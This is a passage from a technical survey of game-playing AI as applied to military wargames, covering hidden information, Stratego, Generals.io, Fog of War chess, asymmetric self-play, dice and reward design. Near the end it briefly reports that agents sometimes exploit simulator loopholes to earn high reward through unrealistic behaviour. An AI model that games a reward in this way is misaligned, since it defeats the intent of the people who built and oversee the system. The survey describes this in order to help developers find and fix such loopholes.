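| Blue attacks north | 0 | 2 |
| Blue attacks south | 1 | 0 |

If Blue always attacks the same side, Red will learn to guard it and Blue will score nothing. Blue therefore has to choose at random, with probabilities that depend on the payoffs in the table. Let *p* be the probability that Blue attacks north. Blue scores 1 − p on average if Red guards north and 2p if Red guards south. These are equal when p = 1/3, and Blue then averages 2/3 whatever Red does, even if Red knows the probabilities. Now let *q* be the probability that Red guards north. Blue averages 2(1 − q) by attacking north and q by attacking south, so Red can hold Blue to 2/3 by choosing q = 2/3.

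Neither side can do better by changing its own probabilities, which makes the pair a *Nash equilibrium*. Blue attacks the more valuable pass only a third of the time, because Red guards it more often. If Blue attacked north half the time, Red could always guard north and hold Blue to 1/2.

In a game with hidden information, the value of a single arrangement of units depends on the players' strategies, whereas a chess position has one value under best play, whoever is playing. The arrangement with the guard in the north, for example, is worth 1 to a Blue player who attacks south, 0 to one who attacks north, and 2/3 to one who randomises correctly. An ordinary search lets Blue see the guard, so it scores this arrangement at 1 and the one with the guard in the south at 2, although both are worth 2/3 at the equilibrium.

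Scoring beliefs instead of arrangements helps only partly. If Blue thinks the guard is in the north with probability *b*, its best attack is worth the larger of 2(1 − b) and b, which is 1 at b = 1/2 and 2/3 at b = 2/3. But the right *b* depends on Red's strategy, which in turn depends on Blue's. Sokota and colleagues point out that the value of a decision depends on how both players act afterwards, how they acted before, and even what they would have done in situations that never arose. An evaluation function like the one AlphaZero learns therefore has no definite quantity to estimate until both sides' strategies are fixed.

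This also causes trouble for self-play. Suppose each side always switches to the best reply to the other's latest choice. Red guards north, so Blue attacks south. Red moves the guard south, Blue attacks north, and Red goes back to guarding north. Each switch improves a player's result against the opponent's current choice, but the players keep repeating the same cycle.

*Regularisation* can damp these cycles by rewarding each side for staying close to random play. In the two-pass game, suppose each side gets a bonus of *w* times its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. The balance point then moves with *w*:

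| Weight *w* | Blue attacks north | Red guards north |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 64% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 69% |
| approaching 0 | 33.3% | 66.7% |

A large bonus makes the balance easy to reach but puts it in the wrong place, so a training run can start with a large bonus and reduce it gradually.

### Stratego

Stratego is a board wargame on a 10 by 10 grid. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on their side and then moves one piece per turn. The opponent sees where a piece is but not what it is. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players reveal theirs, and usually the lower-ranking one leaves the board. Capturing the enemy Flag wins the game.

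DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) was the first program to play Stratego at near expert level. It learned by self-play with a form of regularisation and did not search during play. It won 42 of 50 counted games on the website Gravon, but Sokota and colleagues argue that most strong players had left the site by then. At the 2023 world championship it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including most of its games against the highest-ranked players it met. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices.

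Sokota and colleagues then built Ataraxos, which became the first program to beat the best human players. *Nature* published the work in 2026. Ataraxos learned entirely from games against itself, and it has separate networks for arranging the pieces and for moving them. The setup network places the 40 pieces one at a time. The move network gives a probability to each legal move and also predicts the result of the game. The setup network supplies the starting positions from which the move network learns, and the results of those games show which setups are good.

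Training starts with strong regularisation and large changes to the networks, then gradually reduces both together. Sokota and colleagues regard this coordination as their main innovation. If the regularisation weakens too fast, play improves quickly at first, but the program becomes predictable, stops learning and is often easy to exploit. If it weakens too slowly, the program stays weak. They also trained the move network only on moves that seemed much better or much worse than expected, which made each round of training about 2.5 times faster and helped the program learn more from each game.

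The beliefs come from a third network, which Sokota and colleagues trained after self-play to predict the types of the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see. This training is possible because the training games record the true types. The network predicts the pieces one at a time, so it can use its earlier predictions in making each new one. This matters because the types are linked. Each side has only one Flag, for example, so if one piece is the Flag, the others are not.

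During a game, Ataraxos chooses a move as follows:

1. The belief network generates a set of likely arrangements of the hidden pieces.
2. For each candidate move, the program plays on from these arrangements for up to 40 moves, with the move network choosing for both sides, and then predicts the result.
3. It averages the predictions for each candidate.
4. It shifts the move network's probabilities towards the candidates with better averages, by a limited amount, and draws its move at random from the new probabilities.

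This resembles determinization, because the program plays on from complete arrangements. But in the simulated games, each side follows a network trained to play from what that side can see, instead of searching for the best play in each arrangement. In the first two-pass example, a simulated Blue that waits still wouldn't know which pass is open and would attack the wrong one half the time, so waiting would correctly score 0.

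Sokota and colleagues measured what each part of the search contributes:

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Move network alone, no search | 2,095 |
| Full search | 2,218 |
| Search with a belief that assumes the opponent moves at random | 2,148 |
| Search free to depart from the move network's probabilities | 1,733 |

The trained belief adds about 70 points, though the margins of error slightly overlap. The last row shows that search without the limit in step 4 makes the program far weaker than no search at all. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search then finds moves that exploit quirks of its own move network but fail against other opponents.

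Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has held the top ranking for more than 600 weeks. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and the match was long partly to let him look for weaknesses. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games. These results are strong evidence of its skill, although a program trained specifically to exploit Ataraxos might find weaknesses that people don't, as one did with DORA in Diplomacy. Players said Ataraxos's pieces were hard to identify from the way they moved. It often put its Flag in a back corner, which people consider difficult to defend.

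Training took 163 million games, about 1/30 as many as DeepNash's, and cost less than $8,000, about 1/500 of DeepNash's computing cost. The cost was low partly because Sokota and colleagues wrote a fast Stratego simulator for graphics processors, aiming for about ten million moves per second. At that rate, the 208 billion moves of the training run take under six hours, leaving most of the week's computing for the networks. A wargame engine that handled 1,000 moves per second would need 6.6 years to simulate as many moves. Many copies of the engine could share the work, but that would cost more than a few thousand dollars.

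The result shows that a program can reach the top level despite an enormous information set. But Stratego hides only what the pieces are, and a player always sees where every enemy piece is. In most wargames, fog of war hides those positions too.

### Generals.io

The online strategy game Generals.io hides the locations of enemy troops. Two players start on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells, each with a base called a general, and try to capture the other's. They see only the cells they own and the cells around those. On each turn, the players simultaneously each move one stack of troops by one cell. When troops fight, the smaller force is subtracted from the larger, so 30 troops attacking 20 leave 10. The game has no randomness after it generates the map. A public scoreboard shows each side's total troops and territory, so a player can tell that an enemy army exists without knowing where it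 is.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for this game in seven days on four graphics processors. The agent is a single network, with no belief network or search, that trains against its current self and is rewarded only for winning or losing. Its input carries information from earlier turns, including where it has seen enemy troops, how many there were and how long ago, and the last 512 turns of the enemy's scoreboard totals. An untrained agent moving at random almost never finds a general 17 cells away, so training started with the two generals only 2 to 6 cells apart and gradually moved them further apart.

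On the public ladder, the agent won 946 of 1,147 rated games over two months. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The half-second turns probably suit a program better than a person, so these scores are weaker evidence of its planning ability than Ataraxos's result is. However, the agent won all 13 rated games against *Human.exe*, a rule-based program that isn't disadvantaged by short turns either. *Human.exe* tries about thirty kinds of plan in a fixed order and tracks where hidden armies might have gone.

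The network seems to have formed beliefs about where the enemy general is, although it was not explicitly trained to. Straka and colleagues found a component in it that focuses on particular areas of the map, each 3 by 3 cells. Once the two sides had met, but before the agent had seen the enemy general, the component focused most strongly on the area containing the general in 32% of turns, and on that area or a neighbouring one in 79%. Random guessing would give 1.6% and 12%. In one game, the focus narrowed over several turns in which nothing happened, possibly because a nearby enemy would have attacked by then. Straka and colleagues caution that they have not shown the agent uses this information to choose its moves.

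Generals.io is the closest of these games to a fog-of-war wargame, but it avoids the problem of large action spaces. A player moves one stack per turn, so even on the biggest map there are at most 23 × 23 × 9 = 4,761 actions.

### Fog of War chess

Zhang and Sandholm's program *Obscuro* plays Fog of War chess with far more search and almost no learning of its own. It builds on methods from poker, where programs beat the best human players by calculating strategies for every hand either player might hold. The programs have to consider hands that neither player has, because a bet with a strong hand works only if the player sometimes makes the same bet with a weak one. Two-player Texas hold'em has about 1.6 million pairs of hands, which fit easily in a computer's memory.

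In Fog of War chess, the corresponding set can reach 10^18 positions, including those that White thinks possible, those that White thinks Black might think possible, and so on. Zhang and Sandholm give two positions, after only two moves by each side, that are linked by nine such steps. Obscuro cuts this chain short by dropping a position if it knows that the opponent knows that it knows the position is not the real one. In theory this can discard a position that matters, but it often works in practice.

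Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with its observations, usually a million or fewer. On each move, it adds at most a few hundred of them, chosen at random, to the search tree left over from its previous move. It then calculates an approximate Nash equilibrium for the small game this tree represents, extends the tree along lines reached by the equilibrium strategies or promising alternatives, and recalculates until it runs out of time. If it judges that randomising is safe, it chooses at random among at most three moves. Otherwise it plays the most likely move in its equilibrium strategy.

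In 1,000 games against the previous best program, also by Zhang and Sandholm, Obscuro won 834, drew 33 and lost 133. It played more than 100 games against people, including the top-ranked player, and Zhang and Sandholm report that it is stronger than any of them.

Part of this design would be hard to copy in a wargame. Obscuro scores new positions with Stockfish, a very strong program for ordinary chess. Stockfish assumes that both players see the whole board, so strategy fusion returns at the edge of the search tree, but its scores are evidently good enough. No wargame has an evaluation function that people have refined for as long as the ones for chess.

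The other obstacle is the length of the list of positions. Blue could list all 2.2 million arrangements of Red's units in the small wargame, but ten different Red units in 200 unseen hexes can be arranged in about 8 × 10^22 ways. A common substitute is a *particle filter*, which keeps a sample of possible states, moves the hidden units in each one forward every turn, and discards states that conflict with what the player sees. The filter can quickly run out of states. Suppose Blue keeps 1,000 arrangements, drawn evenly from the 2.2 million, and then discovers two Red units. Only one arrangement in 40 × 39 = 1,560 has both units in the right hexes, so the sample probably contains none. A belief network like the one in Ataraxos avoids this by generating new arrangements that fit the discovery, but it first needs millions of training games.

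### Sensors, unknown capabilities and late reports

In Fog of War chess and Generals.io, the positions of a player's pieces or troops determine what the player sees. In many wargames, players also decide when to use their sensors. A ship that switches on its radar or active sonar may find the enemy, but it also gives away its own position. This resembles the decision about scouting the passes, except that the risk depends on whether the enemy is listening. Controlling sensors also enlarges the action space. If each of Blue's six units could switch a sensor on or off every turn, Blue would have 64 times as many joint actions, or about 3 billion.

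Real sensors also miss things. In Fog of War chess, a player who can see a square knows whether it is empty, so Obscuro can rule out every position that conflicts with what it sees. Suppose a sensor detects a submarine 70% of the time when one is present, and Blue thinks there is an even chance that one is in the area. If the sensor finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.5), or about 23%. Blue's belief has changed, but its information set hasn't shrunk, because Blue still can't rule out either possibility.

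Goodman and colleagues note that a player may also not know what an enemy unit can do, even after seeing it. Stratego has a mild version of this, but both players know the full list of pieces and the rules for each. In a wargame, a player may not know the range of an enemy missile. If each of the four Red units could have any of three ranges, Blue's information set grows by a factor of 3^4 = 81, to about 178 million. The program would also need training games with many different enemy capabilities. Someone would have to decide which capabilities are plausible, because a program can learn how best to use a known missile through self-play, but not what range an unknown one has.

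Ataraxos, the Generals.io agent and Obscuro all have complete and immediate knowledge of their own forces. Commanders in umpired games often don't, because they depend on reports. Goodman and colleagues give the example of a unit under unexpected fire, which reports the attack and perhaps a rough estimate of the enemy's strength. They expected future computer wargames to restrict reports in this way too.

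When reports are late or partial, players are uncertain about their own units too. Suppose Blue has ordered six units forward and has heard nothing back. If each may have arrived, stopped halfway or never left, there are 3^6 = 729 possible arrangements of Blue's units. Combined with the 2,193,360 arrangements of Red units, that makes about 1.6 billion states. Blue also can't tell whether a silent unit has seen nothing, lost contact or been destroyed.

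The theory can handle all of this, because the definitions of information set and belief don't depend on whose units are hidden. One way to model it is to let each unit act on what it sees locally and to treat sending a message as an action with a penalty. Goodman and colleagues found little research on this in games, apart from card games such as bridge and Hanabi. In Hanabi, players cooperate by giving each other limited hints, because each sees only their teammates' cards. Sokota and colleagues also applied their method to Hanabi and set new records with two to five players, averaging 24.65 out of 25 points with two. These results are encouraging, but Hanabi hints are always true and arrive at once.

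## Asymmetry between the two sides

Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent learned by playing against themselves, in games where both players have the same kinds of pieces and the same goal. In the small wargame, Blue and Red have different forces and goals. A program that learns to play Blue doesn't automatically learn to play Red, so it isn't obvious that it can train against a copy of itself.

### Kinds of asymmetry

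An *asymmetry* is a difference between the two sides in forces, goals, position, information or rules. Wargame scenarios often have several. The table compares the small wargame with some asymmetric board games.

| Kind | In the small wargame | In a board game |
|---|---|---|
| Forces | Blue has six units, Red has four | Tablut: 16 attackers face a king and eight defenders |
| Goals | Blue must hold the town after turn 10, Red must prevent it | Tablut: one side tries to capture the king, the other to get him to a corner |
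| Position | Red starts near the town, Blue has to get there | Tablut: the king starts in the centre |
| Information | None, if Red also has to be next to a unit to see it | Scotland Yard: the fugitive sees the detectives, who see him only in certain rounds |
| Rules | One side moves first | Fox and Geese: the fox and the geese have different moves |

*Securing Equal Share* (2024) gives an exact test of symmetry for games in which each player makes a single choice. A game is symmetric if both players have the same options and the payoffs depend only on which options they choose, not on who chooses them. If one player's gain is the other's loss, then U(a, b) = −U(b, a), where U is the first player's payoff, *a* is that player's choice and *b* is the opponent's. The game of the two passes fails this test. Blue scores 2 by attacking north when Red guards south, so in a symmetric game it would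 score −2 by attacking south when Red guards north, but it scores 1.

For longer games, *First-Order Problem Solving through Neural MCTS based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers whether relabelling can swap the two players and still leave a legal position. In chess, a program can do this by swapping the colours and turning the board around, but in a wargame where Blue has six units and Red has four, no relabelling turns one force into the other.

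Asymmetry is different from imbalance. A scenario is unbalanced if one side would win more than half the games between two perfect players. The small wargame is asymmetric however often Blue wins, and with the right terrain around the town it could be balanced. Nobody knows how to play a real wargame perfectly, so people estimate balance from games between players of similar strength. The estimate can change with the players' skill. If Blue's attack needs careful coordination, Red may win nearly every game between beginners, while Blue may win nearly every game between experts.

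Moving first is a small asymmetry in the rules that can give one side an advantage. In chess, White's advantage is slight. It can be larger in a wargame, where the first player may move a whole army before the other side can respond. On random terrain, Palma and colleagues' program had a win rate about 12 percentage points higher against Goal Rush when it moved first. They explain that the first player also gets its armoured reinforcement first and can use it to overrun the defence. On their symmetric map, the program did slightly better moving second, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

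StarCraft II is hard to classify as symmetric or asymmetric. Goodman and colleagues count it as asymmetric because its factions, or races, differ. In *Mastering Asymmetrical Multiplayer Game with Multi-Agent Asymmetric-Evolution Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023) count it as symmetric because both sides have the same rules and goals, and a network can take the race as one more input. A match between two particular races is asymmetric, but the full game is symmetric because both players pick from the same list of races. How much the distinction matters for training depends on how well what a program learns with one race transfers to another. AlphaStar's developers trained a separate agent for each race.

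Stratego is symmetric apart from who moves first, because both players have the same 40 pieces and the same choice of arrangements. This is true even though they usually start with different arrangements and each knows things the other doesn't. A scenario that prescribed one arrangement for Blue and another for Red would be asymmetric. The small wargame would be asymmetric even if Red had six units too, because the sides would still have different goals.

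### The argument against self-play

Goodman and colleagues argued in 2020 that asymmetry makes self-play hard to use in wargames, and Yin and colleagues made a stronger version of the argument in 2021. Its steps are as follows:

1. A program learns best against an opponent of about its own strength. Against one that is far too weak or too strong, the result hardly depends on what the program does.
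2. In a symmetric game, a copy of the program is such an opponent, and it costs nothing to make.
3. In an asymmetric game, a policy learned for Blue does not work for Red.
4. The copy is therefore no use as an opponent, and self-play fails.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the formula behind the free opponent. If *x* describes the program's own side and *y* the enemy's, the second player swaps them and applies the same policy:

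π₂(x, y) = π₁(y, x)

In the two-pass game, where this formula doesn't apply, a program that uses it learns Red's strategy for Blue. Suppose Blue attacks north with probability *p*, and its copy plays Red by guarding north with the same probability. Blue averages 2(1 − p) by attacking north and *p* by attacking south. Training can only settle where these are equal, at p = 2/3, which is the correct probability for Red to guard north. Blue should attack north with probability 1/3. Against the trained policy, a real Red can always guard north, which holds Blue to an average of 1/3, half of what correct play would give it.

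So a policy for Blue can be a bad policy for Red, but the last step wrongly assumes that the program has learned only Blue. *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* (2017) describes a standard construction in which the players draw lots for their roles before each game. Including the draw makes any such game symmetric, because both players have the same chance of each role. A policy for this larger game has to cover both roles, so a copy of it is a proper opponent. In the two-pass game, the policy consists of two probabilities, one for attacking north as Blue and one for guarding north as Red.

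Asymmetry between the sides means a program needs more training, but perhaps only about twice as much. When a Go program plays a copy of itself, both players' moves help to train the same policy. In an asymmetric game, only one side's moves train each role, so the program needs twice as many games if nothing it learns in one role helps in the other. One role may also be much harder to learn.

Self-play has worked in at least one asymmetric game, the card game DouDiZhu, in which one player, the landlord, faces two peasants who cooperate. DouZero learned a separate network for each of the three players without human games, and ranked first among 344 programs on the Botzone website. Yin and colleagues included DouZero in their survey, yet wrote that existing self-play methods cannot deal with asymmetric games. Goodman and colleagues made the weaker claim that asymmetry prevents the "easy use"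 of self-play, and wrote that there is no reason to expect Blue's policy to be a good model of Red.

Drawing lots for sides guarantees that a program and its copy are equally strong across both roles, but Blue may still win 98% of the games.

### AlphaZero on Tablut

*Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut* (Lees and Matiisen, April 2026) tested how well self-play copes with asymmetry. Tablut is an old board game from northern Europe, played on a 9 by 9 board. All pieces move like rooks in chess, and a player captures an enemy piece by trapping it between two of their own. The attackers win by capturing the king, and the defenders win by moving him to a corner. Tablut has no dice or hidden information, and players move one piece at a time, so of the difficulties covered so far, it shares only asymmetry with wargames.

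The original AlphaZero network has two outputs, move probabilities and a predicted result, and uses them for both players. Lees and Matiisen gave the attacker and the defender their own pairs of outputs. The layers before the outputs are shared, so both roles can use general features such as which pieces are free to move and which are in danger. During tree search, the program uses the outputs for the side to move.

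They trained this network for 100 rounds of self-play, with 128 simulations per move, on two graphics processors. At first, newer versions began to do worse against older ones. Lees and Matiisen call this forgetting between roles, although a program can also forget how to beat its older versions in a symmetric game. They used three fixes:

- They rotated positions at random by multiples of 90 degrees, so that the network saw more varied examples.
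- They trained on positions from the last 16 rounds instead of the last 8.
- They played 25% of the training games against randomly chosen older versions, with the current version alternating between attacker and defender.

Adding the first two together made the final program clearly stronger, and adding the third improved it again. None of these fixes is specific to asymmetric games, and OpenAI Five also trained partly against older versions of itself. Lees and Matiisen did not report results for a version with shared outputs, so their comparison doesn't show how much separate outputs helped.

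The final program reached an Elo rating of 1,235, on a scale where the untrained network is rated 0. By the usual Elo formula, it should score about 99.9% against that network, which is a very weak opponent. The program did not play people or other programs, so its strength at Tablut is unknown.

Until round 75, the program won roughly 70% to 80% of its games against older versions in either role. After that, its win rate rose to 86% as attacker and fell to 52% as defender. By the end, the attacker won about 65% of the games the program played against itself. Lees and Matiisen suggest that either their version of the rules favours the attacker or good defence is harder to learn, but did not test which.

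The defence's win rate could have fallen to 52% without the defence getting worse. The older versions in the test included more and more good attackers as training went on, so a defender that had stopped improving, or was improving slowly, would win less often. Lees and Matiisen could check this by having the defenders from rounds 75 and 100 play the same attacker.

### Training two separate policies

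Sun and colleagues trained a separate policy for each role in *Tom & Jerry*, an online game in which one cat plays against four mice. The mice have to cooperate, and neither side sees everything. They found no earlier program that had reached the level of professional players in this type of game. Playing the mice, their program won 64 of 65 matches (98.5%) against top human players. This is much stronger evidence than the Tablut result, although these matches did not test how well the program plays the cat.

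Sun and colleagues also explain why separate policies can make training unstable. In ordinary self-play, a program that gets worse for a while also faces a weaker opponent, so it has a chance to recover. A separately trained opponent keeps improving even while the program gets worse. The side that falls behind loses most of its games, and trying new things usually makes it lose even more. The stronger side rarely faces bad positions, so it forgets how to play from them.

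The mice won almost no games early on, so Sun and colleagues adjusted the share of computing power used to generate each side's games, keeping the mice's share between 50% and 80%. For example, if the cat won 80% of the test games and the mice won 20%, the mice's share rose by a quarter of the difference, or 15 percentage points. Each side also played 20% of its games against older versions of its opponent, mostly ones that could still beat it. A version it beat 40% of the time was six times as likely to be chosen as one it beat 90% of the time.

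The program learned without human games but relied on human knowledge. Sun and colleagues designed intermediate rewards for both roles, partly to keep the win rates close. Asymmetry adds work for anyone who builds knowledge into a program, because knowledge about one side may not apply to the other.

Self-play has also worked in a game where the sides have different information. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) applied one method to chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard. In Scotland Yard, a team of detectives has 24 rounds to catch a fugitive in London. They see what kind of transport he uses in every round, but his location only in some. *Student of Games* learned through self-play and search, with a network that estimates values for both sides. The best earlier program, PimBot, relies on determinization and on rules of thumb written for the game. *Student of Games*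 won 55% of its games against PimBot, even when PimBot ran 10 million simulations per move and *Student of Games* ran only 400.

The argument against self-play therefore shows only that asymmetry makes training less stable and more computationally demanding, not that self-play is impossible. However, none of these games combines asymmetry with the huge action spaces of wargames, and training both sides of a large wargame would take a lot of computation.

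### Measuring strength by swapping sides

Asymmetry also makes it harder to tell which of two programs is better. Suppose programs A and B play a scenario many times, and no game ends in a draw.

| | Blue wins | Red wins |
|---|---|---|
| A plays Blue, B plays Red | 40% | 60% |
| B plays Blue, A plays Red | 25% | 75% |

A is the stronger player. It wins 40% of its games as Blue and 75% as Red, which averages 57.5% over an equal number of games on each side. It also does better than B in each role, since B wins 25% as Blue and 60% as Red. The scenario favours Red when these two programs play it, so someone who tested A only as Blue would see it lose 60% of its games and wrongly conclude that it is weaker than B.

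Swapping sides is routine even in games where the difference between them is small. When Schmid and colleagues compared chess programs, each pair played 200 games, with each program playing White in half of them. Lees and Matiisen used a rating method that estimates one side's advantage along with each program's strength.

The average over both sides is the right measure of general skill, but it isn't always the number a user needs. If the program will only play Red against human trainees, its results as Blue don't matter. An average can also hide the fact that a program plays one side very well and the other badly, so it's better to report the result for each side along with the average.

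A program's results against itself can't measure its strength, because counting both sides, it always wins half of those games, however well it plays. The attacker's 65% in Tablut therefore reflects the balance between the two roles at the program's current level.

Lopsided scenarios need far more test games. In the example above, about 76 games on each side are enough for A's lead over 50% to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. If Red nearly always wins, and A wins 3% of its games as Blue and 99% as Red, its average is 51% and the same test needs about 390 games on each side. A may still be much better than B, which wins only 1% of its games as Blue, but their overall win rates are close. In a wargame with victory points, comparing A's and B's scores on the same side can reveal the difference in fewer games.

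### When one side nearly always wins

A lopsided scenario also gives a program less to learn from. Suppose Blue wins 98% of self-play games, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1. After each game, a common form of reinforcement learning makes all the winner's actions more likely and all the loser's actions less likely. It therefore rewards Blue's bad moves and punishes Red's good ones in nearly every game. These errors cancel out over enough games, but with a limited number they can outweigh the useful part of the signal.

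The usual remedy is to subtract a *baseline*, the expected result, from the actual result. Each side needs its own baseline. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GameSmith* that the average result over both sides of such a game is always zero, so subtracting it would change nothing. Blue's average is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, so with that baseline a win counts for only 0.04 and a loss for −1.96. Red's baseline is −0.96, so a loss counts for −0.04 and a win for 1.96.

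*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested separate baselines on a language model that learned tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker and a negotiation game by self-play. A single network played both roles and was told which one it had. Training was stable with a separate baseline for each role in each game. Without separate baselines, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. These games are tiny and only mildly asymmetric, so the problem could well be worse in a wargame.

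A program that trains on many scenarios needs a baseline for each side in each scenario, but it may play each scenario only a few times. Li and colleagues trained language models on hundreds of small game variants. They calculated each baseline by combining the average result of the same side's other recent games with a prediction based on the variant's rules and size. In their main setting, with five games per variant, the average and the prediction count equally. If Red lost its other four games, for an average of −1, and the prediction is −0.6, the baseline is −0.8.

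Baselines reduce noise, but they can't supply missing information. If Blue wins 98% of 1,000 games, Red has only 20 wins to learn from. If Red never wins, its average reward is −1, so subtracting that baseline from each loss leaves zero, and Red learns nothing from the results.

Palma and colleagues tested an asymmetric scenario in which two units attack one. Their program soon won every game as the stronger side against an opponent that moved at random, but it never won more than 35% as the weaker side, even with further training. They suggest that the weaker side's best plan is to hold a good defensive position and wait for a mistake, so the program rarely reached positions it could win and had little chance to learn how to play them. Giving the weaker side an extra unit at the start of training and removing it later could create more of these positions.

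## Chance, delayed results and changing scenarios

In the small wargame, dice decide combat, nobody knows who has won until after turn 10, and the next game may use a different map. Other games share most of these difficulties. Backgammon has dice, a chess player gets the result only at the end, and StarCraft II has many maps. But a new scenario can change more in a wargame, including the objective, and some professional wargames run more slowly.

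### Dice and search

Suppose Blue makes three attacks in a turn, each resolved by a die roll with six possible results. One joint action then has 6^3 = 216 possible outcomes. If Red also makes three attacks, a full turn has 216^2 = 46,656 outcomes for each pair of orders.

Minimax assumes that a player chooses every branch of the tree, which isn't true of a die roll. An extension called *expectiminimax* adds points where the program averages over the possible rolls, weighted by their probabilities. At a million positions per second, scoring every pair of orders one turn ahead would take 71 days without dice, but about 9,000 years with 46,656 dice outcomes per pair.

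Goodman and colleagues add that dice make it harder to skip branches. Suppose scores run from −1 to 1 and Blue has already found orders worth 0.5. Without dice, the program can reject another set of orders as soon as it finds one Red reply that scores −1. With a six-sided die, one roll that scores −1 isn't enough to reject the orders, because the average is still 0.67 if the other five rolls all score 1. The program has to find a second roll that scores −1, which limits the average to 0.33, before it can reject them.

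Sampling avoids most of this work. The program rolls the dice in each simulated game and follows only the result that comes up. The error in the average result depends on the number of samples, not on the number of possible outcomes. If each game ends in a win or a loss, 100 samples give a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, whether the orders have 216 outcomes or 46,656. Monte Carlo tree search and reinforcement learning already learn from samples, so they can handle dice without modification.

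Dice slow learning down. On the combat results table described earlier, in an attack at odds of 3 to 1, the attacker loses 0.67 points on average and the defender loses 1. That is a good exchange for the attacker, but on half the rolls only the attacker loses anything. A program needs results from many such attacks to distinguish a bad decision from bad luck.

Dice make it harder to win by memorising. Goodman and colleagues describe how a program can learn a precise route through one level of *Pac-Man*, where the ghosts move predictably, and be no better prepared for the next level. In a wargame with dice, a fixed list of orders is much less useful because the second attack depends on how the first one went.

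### Rare events

Some outcomes are rare but decide the game. Goodman and colleagues give the example of a lucky missile that sinks Blue's only aircraft carrier early on, in perhaps 2% to 5% of games. The number of games needed to estimate such a probability is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

where *p* is the probability, *e* is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a 5% event and a margin of one percentage point, this gives about 1,800 games. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

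People can usually play a professional wargame a few times at most, not 1,800 times. In three games, an event with a 5% chance per game has a 14% chance of happening at least once. If the carrier does sink, the umpires may record the loss, go back, and continue as if the missile had missed. Programs can play enough games to measure the risk, but their estimate depends on how well they defend the carrier.

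Rare events also affect a program's choice of move. If the program simulates each option 100 times and the carrier has a 5% chance of sinking whichever it chooses, it will see about five sinkings per option, but it could easily see three for one option and seven for another. It may then prefer the first only because fewer missiles happened to hit in those simulations.

*The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) describes a student game at the US Naval War College in which a small Red force badly damaged a larger Blue fleet by luck. Red needed a 1 or 2 on a ten-sided die to score a hit, and hit five times in a row. A Blue player complained, "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" The probability of five such rolls is 0.2^5, or about 3 in 10,000. But in a game with 50 such rolls, the chance of at least one run of five is about 1%.

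Rubel points out that a freak result does little harm among a thousand repetitions, but most wargames are played only once. One alternative he discusses is a table that always gives the same result for the same odds. Palma and colleagues' hex-and-counter game and Generals.io both resolve combat without dice, so success in those games doesn't show whether programs can learn from noisy combat results.

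### Points that mislead

Many wargames, unlike chess, keep a running score that gives a program feedback before the end of the game. Goodman and colleagues warn that this score can mislead the program when it has to accept losses now for a gain later.

Suppose a programmer gives Blue 10 points for holding a town after turn 10 and deducts 1 point for each unit lost. On turn 3, Blue can assault a hill that overlooks the town. Blue would lose two units, but its chance of holding the town would rise from 20% to 60%. On average, the assault would gain 10 × 0.4 = 4 points and lose 2, so Blue should attack.

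A program that searches only three turns ahead counts the two lost units but not the later gain, unless its evaluation function gives credit for the hill. A learning program can make the same mistake if it *discounts* later rewards, multiplying them by a fixed factor for each turn of delay. With a factor of 0.9, the gain seven turns later counts for 4 × 0.9^7 = 1.91 points and the program stays off the hill, but with a factor of 0.95 it counts for 2.79 points and the program attacks.

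In this example the points are only a training aid, because only the town counts under the small wargame's rules. In *Flashpoint Campaigns*, however, victory points are the official result. If a scenario deducts too many points for casualties, a program that refuses to attack is playing correctly, and the scenario's designer has made the mistake. Goodman and colleagues note that a badly balanced points scale can produce implausible play. It can also discourage a program from exploring plans the designer didn't think of.

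The simplest way to avoid misleading points is to reward only the final result. A program then needs more games to learn which of its many orders mattered. Straka and colleagues showed that this is feasible even in long games. Their Generals.io agent learned only from wins and losses, in games that averaged about 730 turns. Hand-designed rewards speed up early training, but the agent turned out not to need them. However, its games took little compute to run, so it could play an enormous number of them. In a slow wargame, a programmer has a much stronger reason to use intermediate rewards and accept the risk that they mislead.

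### The last turn

A wargame stops after a set number of turns, but the war it represents would go on. Rubel writes that players have no "tomorrow" to provide for after the last move, and lists this among the reasons they take more risks than real commanders would. Goodman and colleagues call this the *last turn effect* and describe it as playing the game rather than the problem. They expect programs to be especially prone to it.

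Suppose Blue holds the town on turn 10 and Red moves last. If Red attacks with all its remaining units, it has a 1 in 6 chance of driving Blue out and loses two units on average. Under the rules of the small wargame, Red should always attack, because otherwise it loses the game and its surviving units are worth nothing. If instead the town is worth 10 points and Red loses 1 point for each lost unit, the attack gains an average of 10/6, or about 1.67, points and loses 2, so Red should hold back.

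Neither answer is evidence of how strong the program is. A program that gambles on the last turn has found the best move under the rules it was given. People who want more realistic play have to change the rules, for instance by scoring the forces that survive or by ending the game on a random turn.

*On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021), which covers experiments with StarCraft II and a military simulator, warns that agents sometimes exploit loopholes in a simulator and learn unrealistic behaviour that earns a high reward. It suggests deliberately using agents to find these loopholes so that developers can fix them. However, if an agent's measured playing strength depends on a loophole, it may not last beyond the next version of the software.

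### Why learned policies overfit

A Go program can specialise in the full-size board. Every serious game uses that board, so Goodman and colleagues remark that teaching the program to play well on a 7 by 7 board would be wasteful. But a wargame program has to deal with new maps, forces and objectives under the same rules.

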